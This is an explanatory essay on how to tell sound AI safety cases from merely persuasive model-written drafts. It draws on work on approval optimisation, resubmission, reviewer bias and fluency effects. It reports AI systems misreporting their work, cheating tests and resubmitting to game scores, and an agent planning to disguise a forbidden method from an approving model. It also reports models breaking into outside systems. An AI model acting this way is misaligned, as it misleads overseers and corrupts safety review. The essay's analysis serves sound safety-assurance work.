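# Telling sound safety arguments from merely persuasive ones when language models write the drafts

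## What a safety argument is and what makes it sound

A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and AI developers have begun to write similar documents about their models. A reviewer then has to decide whether to accept the case. Language models have made that decision harder, because they can draft a case that reads well and persuades the reviewer even though a step is missing or the evidence does not support the claim.

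*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the usual safety engineering definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in one particular use and setting. A safety case for a lift in an office block therefore does not show that the same lift is safe in a mine. The safety argument is the reasoning in the document that connects evidence and assumptions to the claim. "Assurance case" is a wider term that also covers documents about security and other properties.

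Safety cases have their roots in the nuclear industry of the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, and Feakins and colleagues date their formal introduction in Britain to 1965. Researchers at the University of York and the firm Adelard developed most of the theory in the 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic, and made an explicit, structured argument the core of the document. Other industries adopted the method, and *Assurance Case Guidance*, from a British club of safety engineers called the SCSC, now covers medicine, cars, rail, aviation, oil and gas, defence and nuclear power. Frontier AI followed from about 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have written them into their safety frameworks. It is unclear whether safety cases make systems safer.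 Habli and colleagues looked for evidence that producing them does more good than spending the same effort on other safety work, and found mostly interviews and anecdotes.

### How claims, reasoning steps and evidence fit together

Much of the shared vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, *Systems and software engineering* (2025). Its final draft defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about an unambiguously defined property. The statement has to give limits on the property's value, limits on the uncertainty, and the period and conditions for which it holds. "The lift is safe" doesn't meet this definition, but "For the next year, with monthly maintenance, the emergency brake will stop a full car if the cable breaks" comes much closer. Evidence is the data the argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. An inference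 is a reasoning step that derives one claim from others.

An author builds the case by splitting the top claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each of them. For the lift, the claim about the brake might split into three: the brake engages when the cable snaps, an engaged brake stops a full car, and maintenance keeps the brake in its tested condition. Test drops can support the second claim but not the third, which needs maintenance records or similar evidence. The split is itself a reasoning step and can be wrong, for instance if the brake has a fourth way to fail.

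Two diagram notations show this structure. Goal structuring notation (GSN) draws the argument as a tree, with the top claim (the "goal") above, the strategies for breaking it down beneath, and the evidence at the bottom. Claims-arguments-evidence is similar but puts a separate box between a claim and its support, where the author explains why the support is enough. This explanation is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI example in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" is linked to evidence with no argument in between.

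The two kinds of link also need different checks. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, observe that people accept a step between claims by thinking about it and understanding the system, while a step from evidence to a claim rests on observation or measurement. A reviewer can check a step between claims by reading and thinking, but checking a step from evidence requires someone who knows what the test measured.

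Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a safety argument for AI. Its chapter on misalignment (roughly, a model working against what its developers or users want) argues through eight numbered claims, several with numbered subclaims. The argument splits the risk into three classes: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that runs through most of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this split an accounting identity, since every case must fall into exactly one class. He's right, so the split can't be wrong, but it also gives no reason to think the risk is low. That conclusion depends entirely on the claims that each part is small. Anthropic avoids calling these documents "safety cases", although their reasoning is a safety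 argument. When it presented an earlier pilot report, it explained that it was setting out the existing level of risk, not arguing that it had achieved a level fixed in advance.

An assurance case can contain every required part and still be wrong. An earlier edition of Part 2 of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, specifies which parts a case must have but states that it sets no requirements on their quality.

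### Convincing and sound

Under the 2025 standard, an assurance case must provide a "convincing and sound argument" for its claim. The standard defines soundness as logicians do. An argument is valid if the truth of all its premises would make the conclusion true, and it is sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. The standard's vocabulary has no separate entry for "convincing". A convincing, or persuasive, argument tends to make its readers accept the conclusion, whether or not it is sound.

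A safety argument can be sound or persuasive without being both. Suppose a company claims that its lift's emergency brake will stop a full car if the cable breaks, and that engineers have run 300 test drops on a rig.

| | Persuasive | Not persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | Two clear pages report that the brake stopped the car in all 300 drops, show that the tested brake is the type in the building, and name the load and maintenance schedule for which the result holds. | The same tests and the same reasoning, scattered over 200 pages of raw logs. The proof that the tested brake matches the installed one sits in an appendix, and the reviewer gives up before reaching it. |
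| **Unsound** | Two equally clear pages report the same 300 drops. The engineers tested an older type of brake with thicker jaws, and the text calls both types "the brake". | One paragraph notes that the manufacturer is forty years old and that nobody has complained. |

A persuasive but unsound case is more dangerous than a sound but unreadable one. A reviewer who can't follow a sound case sends it back, and the company loses a few weeks rewriting it. But if an unsound case persuades the reviewer, the lift opens without having been shown to be safe. Reading two clear pages about the wrong brake also feels much the same as reading two clear pages about the right one.

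Bloomfield and colleagues phrase soundness slightly differently from the standard, calling an argument sound if "we believe its premises to be true". This difference causes trouble because the soundness of an argument about a brake depends on the brake itself, but a reviewer approves the argument based on beliefs about the brake, which persuasive writing can change.

An argument can also have a true conclusion without being sound. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, examines the misalignment chapter of the August report. The review was fairly light and based only on the report's internal version. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, rather than to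 safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reviewers who already agree with a conclusion still have to check the argument for it. If a model is safe because its capabilities are limited, an argument that rests on something else will look just as good once those limits are gone.

### Why "sound" has to leave room for uncertainty

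Under a strict reading of the logicians' definition, nothing would belong in the top row of the table, because no number of successful drops makes it certain that the next one will succeed. Most safety arguments are inductive in the same way. They reason from observed cases to unobserved ones, so the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false.

The standard's definition of a claim avoids this problem by letting the claim include its own uncertainty. If the brake failed in a fraction *p* of drops, and drops were independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)^300, or about 4.9% for *p* = 1%. The tests therefore support the claim that "the brake fails in fewer than 1 drop in 100, at 95% confidence, in conditions like those on the rig", but not the claim that "the brake will always hold". The argument for the more limited claim can be sound in the full sense.

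This works for doubt that can be quantified. The phrase "in conditions like those on the rig" introduces doubt that can't be, because no formula measures how closely a rig resembles a lift shaft in its twentieth winter. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for such doubt, describing an assurance case as close to a logical proof without quite being one, since its writers may knowingly accept some residual doubts, such as a step that is not deductive or a premise with an imperfect justification. A safety argument is therefore sound if its premises are true and its steps justify the conclusion as strongly as it is stated. An author who leaves a doubt unresolved has to say so and weaken the claim to match.

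Safety arguments for AI systems usually express the strength of a claim in words. Anthropic's third claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It rests on four subclaims, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", which draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training these particular models received, and an assessment of their behaviour. Four findings of that strength may together justify "very unlikely", but that inference needs its own justification. Mowshowitz also complains that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, which leaves the overall verdict "kind of vibey". Careful readers who disagree about what would make a claim false will struggle to agree on whether the argument for it is sound.

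### What models already do in safety reports

The August report contains a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is Anthropic's family of models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave an instance of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, for a chapter that is more than sixty pages long in its published form.

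The model begins its review by declaring a conflict of interest, since it is a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models. It calls the chapter candid and largely faithful, then makes three criticisms. The first is that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second is that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The third is that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was, in the model's judgement, among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, and published anyway. The criticisms are useful, and an outsider with only the public text could hardly have made them, but they do not show how many problems the review missed. At least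 one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, has a similar section, listed as "Claude's review of this assessment" near the start of its alignment chapter.

Models also produce some of the evidence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched its records for further cases after Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. AI agents first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but they missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found a fourth incident in that set later, while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity.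 This finding is now a premise in a safety argument, and it is only as reliable as Claude's review of those 9.2 million transcripts, which were too many for any human team to read.

These examples show models reviewing a draft or sorting the evidence for it, but they don't show how much of the prose in such reports a model writes. Drafting is a small step beyond those tasks. The Next Web reports that Claude already writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, and Habli and colleagues list automatically generating safety cases among the field's growing research topics. A reviewer should be ready for a draft that a model wrote in whole or in part.

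### An invented draft: Model M

Suppose a developer wants to let a new system, Model M, work on its internal research, including experiments on the safety of later models. The worry is sabotage. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic gives the example of altering the results of safety research.

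The developer has three pieces of evidence, labelled E1 to E3, and asks a language model to write them up for the review board. One of them comes from an interpretability probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property in a model's internal activity. The draft reads:

> Model M will not sabotage the research it is given in internal use. Three lines of evidence support this conclusion. First, Model M completed 400 simulated tasks with no instances of sabotage (E1). Second, an interpretability probe of the model's internals found "no significant signs" of deceptive intent (E2). Third, outside testers spent two weeks examining the model and found nothing (E3). Each line of evidence covers a different place where a problem might have gone unnoticed: the model's behaviour, its internal reasoning, and what its own developers might overlook. The agreement between all three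 gives strong grounds for confidence. We therefore conclude that Model M is safe to use for internal research.

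## Why a model's draft can persuade without being sound

The draft for Model M reads well, but it could be unsound even if the model that wrote it never meant to deceive the review board. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and eventually write the safety assessment for the next generation of agents. They set aside agents that scheme, meaning those that strategically pursue a hidden objective, and argue that the assessments could still be "compelling but catastrophically misleading". Part of their argument concerns combining pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. The rest applies to single outputs, such as one draft or one experimental report.

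### Where the errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task doesn't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are hard to supervise because "human judgement is systematically flawed" on them. Counting Model M's 400 simulated tasks is crisp, but deciding how much they reveal about its conduct in real research is fuzzy and hard to supervise, because nobody can safely put the model where it could do serious damage and watch what happens. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and probes, and judge how relevant they are.

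Scientists have often misjudged evidence in this way. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and special relativity led them to abandon it. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing, but an overoptimistic safety assessment may lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. This premise seems right for the most important steps in a safety argument, and it also applies to work that looks clear-cut. For example, an agent that attacks a model to find its faults must decide which behaviours to look for, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report.

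The second premise is optimisation for approval, which means training a model, or selecting its outputs, by whether reviewers accept the outputs rather than by whether they are correct. The two standards agree when reviewers judge well, but otherwise training removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the rest. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, of which reviewers catch 80. Training on their verdicts removes 75 of those 80 and none of the 20 they miss. The drafts now contain 25 errors, a quarter of the original number, but reviewers find only 5, a sixteenth of what they found before, so they overestimate the improvement. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could make the remaining errors harder to spot.

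Models also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a filename from which the model under test can tell that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. If the files behind Model M's 400 tasks had names like this, the clean result would be very weak evidence, and the review board would not find out about the filenames from the draft.

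Agents can also produce far more research than people can, which means more errors in total and more pressure on reviewers to read quickly. Finally, a future safety argument might depend on concepts that no human can follow. This premise matters least for now, because a review board can refuse an argument it doesn't understand. But Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with aligning superhuman systems, and once those systems exist, refusing may mean giving up a lot.

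### What resubmission does to a review

A developer can optimise for approval without training anything, just by resubmitting. Suppose that 70% of drafts are sound, and that reviewers pass 90% of the sound drafts and 30% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 drafts they accept 63 sound ones and 9 unsound ones, so 12.5% of accepted drafts are unsound. Now let the developer reword a rejected draft and send it back, up to five tries in all. Nearly every sound draft passes eventually. An unsound draft fails all five times with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so 83% of unsound drafts get through as well. The unsound share of accepted drafts rises to

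0.3 × (1 − 0.7^5) / [0.3 × (1 − 0.7^5) + 0.7 × (1 − 0.1^5)] ≈ 26%.

Without a limit on tries, the share reaches 30%, the same as with no review. The table compares these reviewers with stricter ones who pass only 10% of unsound drafts.

| Tries allowed | Unsound share of accepted drafts, if reviewers pass 30% of unsound drafts | The same, if they pass 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 7.6% |
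| 3 | 22.0% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| No limit | 30.0% | 30.0% |

The stricter reviewers do worse when a draft can be submitted five times than the laxer ones do when it can be submitted only once. Reducing the number of resubmissions can therefore help more than a threefold improvement in the reviewers.

These figures assume that the tries are independent, so an unsound draft has the same 30% chance of passing each time, and that rewording never repairs the reasoning. Real reviews will break both assumptions. If the same reviewer sees every version and remembers the flaw, the verdict may never change, and the unsound share stays at 12.5%. If the developer tells the model why the reviewers objected and the model fixes only the wording, the draft's chance of passing may rise with each try. A pass rate that climbs from 30% to 70% over the five tries gives an unsound share of 29%. If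 the model instead uses the objections to fix the argument, resubmission works as intended and the unsound share falls. A reviewer who sees only the accepted draft can't tell which of these happened, so the review record has to include the rejected versions and what changed between them.

### What approval training did to human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how approval training affects real people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

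The team used two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The evaluators, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The team had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the students' own checks.

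| Setting | Rise in evaluators' approval after training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained models. They used their full three minutes on the questions for both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly, in one case with economic statistics. It also kept to one answer, while the untrained version sometimes began by defending one choice and ended up defending the other.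 The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, the kind of evidence E2 supplies for Model M. It did little better than chance on their programming model, although probing had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

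*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports two problems in the code behind what had looked like direct evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. The reward model never saw the passage that the question was about, so it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. The question-answering model saw only a short opening piece of the passage during training, and in about 86–88% of cases that piece did not contain enough information to settle the question. The original paper mentions neither problem. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two question-answering settings with a newer model and the whole passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other question-answering setting, nor did they rerun the programming experiment, in which they found milder truncation.

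The numbers in the table are therefore better read as showing what can happen when neither the model nor the grader has the information needed to be right, and they are poor evidence about RLHF in general. Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the reward model deliberately, since human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either. That is an odd choice for a reading test, but a board reviewing Model M may well be in the same position if it receives the draft without the 400 transcripts behind it. Even this narrower reading is uncertain. When Chandna and colleagues restored the truncation but kept the newer model, it learned little beyond guessing, yet its accuracy no longer fell during training as it had in the original setup. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, only that this experiment shows how strong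 the incentive is in practice. Their successful rerun also supports the practical point that being right is the easier way to win approval when the grader has access to the source material.

### How often models overstate their work

Developers now test whether models report their own work honestly, mostly on coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite two 2026 results on impossible tasks. GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. Later models look better on at least one measure. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's June system card, Fable 5 gave dishonest code summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

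The same system card also reports problems in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises its account of 886 real sessions inside Anthropic, which include recurring cases where Mythos 5 skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic later asked this model to review its August risk report. Anthropic found a later release, Mythos 5.1, less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed some developers' instructions to assert claims that it knew to be false. A request to write up why Model M is safe comes close to such an instruction if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

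Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are "currently relatively easy to catch", and the drop to 4.6% does support the optimists. Better drafting also limits the damage from resubmission. If only 5% of a model's drafts were unsound, retries could not push the unsound share of accepted drafts above 5%, as long as reviewers pass sound drafts at least as often as unsound ones. But the measured rates come from tests in which a grader can compare a code summary with the code, or a report of success with a task known to be impossible. They don't measure how often a model's safety argument is unsound. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own tests in an update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

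### A safety case written by GPT-4o

In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang had GPT-4o, now an old model, write safety cases for the part of an open-source self-driving system that predicts where other road users will go. They had first written one by hand. GPT-4o then wrote five drafts with expert help in the prompt (a worked example, facts about the system, and rules for the notation and the argument template) and five from a bare request. The drafts with expert help averaged 0.82 in semantic similarity to the hand-written case, and the others averaged 0.21.

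Expert input made GPT-4o's output look much more like an expert's, but Odu and colleagues left a manual assessment of its argument to future work. Some of the similarity came from the expert help itself, which included material that the team had prepared for its own case. Text similarity is also a poor guide to soundness, because a case claiming that the tests covered night driving would share nearly all its words with one claiming that they didn't.

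The hand-written original has weak points that a model imitating it perfectly would have reproduced. It assumes that nobody had detected any erroneous behaviour in the component. It also requires the predicted positions of obstacles to be accurate to 0.001 metres on average, which is hardly realistic for forecasting where a pedestrian will walk. Two of the authors reviewed the first draft against nine criteria and gave it an average score of 1.28, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

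Human drafts also contain errors that human reviewers miss. People write for approval too, since a consultant whose safety cases get accepted will find more work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has the same problem and claim only that it is worse with models. They argue for this difference but do not measure it. The clearest difference is probably how much work another try takes. A person who has to rewrite a safety case five times loses weeks and may start to wonder whether the argument is sound, whereas a model can produce five rewordings in an afternoon.

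Reviewers could respond by trusting every model-written draft less. That would protect them from false confidence, but it would also give sound drafts less credit than they deserve. To discount by the right amount, reviewers would need to know how many unsound drafts they accept, and they can't learn that from the accepted drafts.

### Whether success on measurable problems carries over

AI agents have already done good alignment research on problems where success can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). In each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score from a separate evaluator.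 For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues note that this comparison favours the agents. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

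Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and warn that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. In their blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they say that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. This is slightly overstated, since language models grade some of the benchmarks. Still, an agent in this setup submits a trained model, and good prose cannot raise that model's score, whereas prose is a large part of what reviewers judge in a safety argument.

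The experiment gives reason to doubt that the success would carry over. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise. Polishing a draft for one review board is much like optimising against a single benchmark. A second board that had never commented on the draft would be the closest equivalent to an unseen benchmark. It would help guard against the first board's quirks, but not against mistakes that nearly all reviewers make.

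The other reason is that a safety argument that gets past its reviewers faces no second test before the system goes into use. The agents' methods did face one, as their cheating shows. Chen and colleagues detected and excluded cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score, which is the resubmission problem again. In eight, it tried to mislead the model that approved proposals. One agent, planning to disguise a forbidden method, reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern if I diversify the phrasings enough". One of the resubmissions reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none of the attempts to mislead the approving model did. Clever phrasing might get a method approved, but the method still had to score well afterwards.

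The well-defined part of the work does carry over. Agents like these could rerun Model M's 400 tasks, recount the results and check that the code did what the report describes. They could also improve Model M's scores on tests for deception. Someone would still have to judge what those scores imply about sabotage in real research, and Chen and colleagues call their benchmarks "only proxies for deployment misalignment".

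A developer who skips the agents' arguments and checks their work only by experiment still has to make that judgement. The developer needs a reason to think the experiments would have come out differently if the system were unsafe. That reason is itself a safety argument, and it needs the same scrutiny as one a person wrote from scratch.

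## How fluency, length and confidence change what readers believe

The way a safety argument is written can raise or lower a reviewer's belief in it for reasons unrelated to whether the argument is sound. Much of the research on this concerns processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. The usual explanation is that readers notice how easy a statement feels but not why, and they treat that ease as a sign of truth if they have little else to go on. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists sources of ease unrelated to what a text claims, such as the contrast between print and page, the font, and the familiarity of a speaker's accent.

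Readers can often reasonably treat fluent writing as a sign of understanding, because someone who understands a system usually explains it more clearly than someone who doesn't. Language models weaken that link because they write as smoothly about a test that doesn't settle a safety question as about one that does.

### Three effects on a review

Fluent, long or confident writing could make readers believe every draft slightly more, whether it is sound or not. It could also make them worse at telling sound drafts from unsound ones, or lead them to check less. The first effect does the least harm, because reviewers can cancel it by applying a stricter standard to every draft.

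Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, shows why. It gives each draft an apparent strength, which follows one bell curve for sound drafts and another of equal width for unsound drafts, and it assumes that reviewers accept every draft above some threshold. The reviewers in the resubmission example passed 90% of sound drafts and 30% of unsound ones. Their ability to discriminate, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

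*d*′ = z(0.90) − z(0.30) = 1.28 + 0.52 ≈ 1.81

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction *p* of the area to its left. Suppose polishing a draft adds half a standard deviation to its apparent strength and, as before, 70% of drafts are sound.

| | Sound drafts accepted | Unsound drafts accepted | Unsound share of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No polishing | 90% | 30% | 12.5% |
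| Every draft polished | 96% | 49% | 17.9% |
| Every draft polished, threshold raised | 90% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Only unsound drafts polished | 90% | 49% | 18.9% |
| Only unsound drafts polished, threshold raised | 78% | 30% | 14.1% |

If every draft gets the same polish, *d*′ stays at 1.81 and reviewers can undo the harm by raising their threshold. Polishing only the unsound drafts lowers *d*′ to 1.31, and reviewers then have to reject more than a fifth of the sound drafts to get back to passing 30% of the unsound ones. Developers come close to doing this when they polish only the drafts that reviewers have rejected, since 21 of the 28 rejected drafts in the example are unsound.

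Less checking also makes reviewers worse at telling drafts apart. A reviewer who never opens the transcripts of Model M's 400 tasks can't use what is in them, whatever the threshold is.

Many experiments on style report only average ratings. They can show that belief rose, but not whether readers became worse judges.

### Legible print and long words

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in highly visible colours (blue and red) and the rest in fainter ones such as yellow. The students judged the fainter statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, about 0.49 standard deviations across 70 studies. A long safety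 case may state its main claim in the summary, the body and the conclusion, so repetition could matter more there than layout.

Readers also judge a text and its author more favorably when the words are simpler. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, gave 71 Stanford undergraduates an excerpt from a graduate admission essay and asked whether they would admit the applicant. For some students, he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. On a scale from −7 (a confident rejection) to 7, the original essays averaged 0.67 and the most heavily altered versions −2.1. Long words did not make the poor essays more acceptable, and he found no reliable sign that they affected good and bad essays differently. In a later experiment he shortened the words in a sociology abstract, and 85 students rated the author's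 intelligence at 4.80 out of 7, against 4.26 for the original (a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations). A hard-to-read font lowered such ratings by a similar amount.

These experiments are small, and the evidence from the first is weaker than reported. Oppenheimer gives a *p*-value below 0.05 for the effect of complexity, but the reported *F* value corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.09. A simple correlation between complexity and ratings does reach the 0.05 level. Still, the effect runs in the same direction in each experiment, and it favours a language model's draft, which is usually easy to read.

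### Jargon, equations and padding

The draft for Model M mentions "an interpretability probe of the model's internals". That sounds like strong evidence to a reader who doesn't know how often such probes fail. The experiments closest to this case add irrelevant science to explanations. In 2008 Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones repeated it in other words. Some explanations of both kinds also mentioned irrelevant brain scans. Mentioning the scans raised the ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts rated good explanations lower when they included the irrelevant material.

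Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a similar study online with 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike in the original study, they found no significant evidence that it raised ratings of bad explanations more than those of good ones, so it may make explanations more believable in general.

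In the same study, expertise did not significantly widen the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations, which should worry anyone who relies on expert review. Good explanations averaged only 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, on a scale from −3 to 3. Some of the experienced academics gave 2 or 3 points to an "explanation" that merely repeated the result. However, only 84 participants had a doctorate or more in neuroscience or a related field, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of expertise.

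Across 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, Bennett and McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on readers' judgments. The effect was stronger when readers rated how satisfied they felt than when they gave a jury verdict or judged how convincing a text was. A review board's decision is more like a verdict than a satisfaction rating, so the ratings above probably overstate the danger. Pictures seem to matter even less. A meta-analysis by Michael and colleagues (2013) found that adding a brain image to an article has little to no effect on whether readers agree with it.

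Adding neuroscience to an explanation usually makes it longer, and readers may simply like length. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, varied neuroscience and length separately and found that each raised ratings by a little over 0.2 points on the same seven-point scale. Good explanations were rated about 0.7 points higher than bad ones, so extra length affected ratings nearly a third as much as quality did. Earlier studies cited in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* found that readers also favour explanations with more causes, and ones that attach an empty label to the thing explained.

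A second experiment by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins directly tested whether people could tell good explanations from bad ones. About 260 people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or called them equal. They chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain, in 72.0% when both did, and in 51.7% when only the bad one did. The jargon therefore made people worse at choosing when only the bad explanation had it, but not when both did. Polish has the same effect in the table when only unsound drafts receive it.

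Equations can impress readers in the same way. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts, one of which ended with an equation taken from an unrelated paper. The equation made no sense in context, but it raised the rating by 4.7 points out of 100, or about 0.22 standard deviations. The gain was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities and social sciences. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not rate the abstract with the equation higher.

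General experience with research didn't help. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Knowing some mathematics probably helps, although Eriksson didn't test that directly.

### Explanations and conversations from language models

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 participants answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o for exam and trivia questions. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models were right on 50–63% of the questions, but participants overestimated this accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even where the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

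The team also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. This internal measure separated right answers from wrong ones better than the participants did, so the models' explanations had left out useful information about their errors. The team then had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the internal measure, participants' estimates came closer to the models' accuracy, and participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These models are old now, but the result is also about how readers respond to explanations.

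Readers can also be confident and wrong when they have evidence to look at. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who judged claims with a model's explanation, with retrieved evidence, or with both. Those who judged wrongly still reported average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw only explanations were less confident than those who saw retrieved evidence, whether they were right or wrong, so evidence apparently reassures people even when they misread it.

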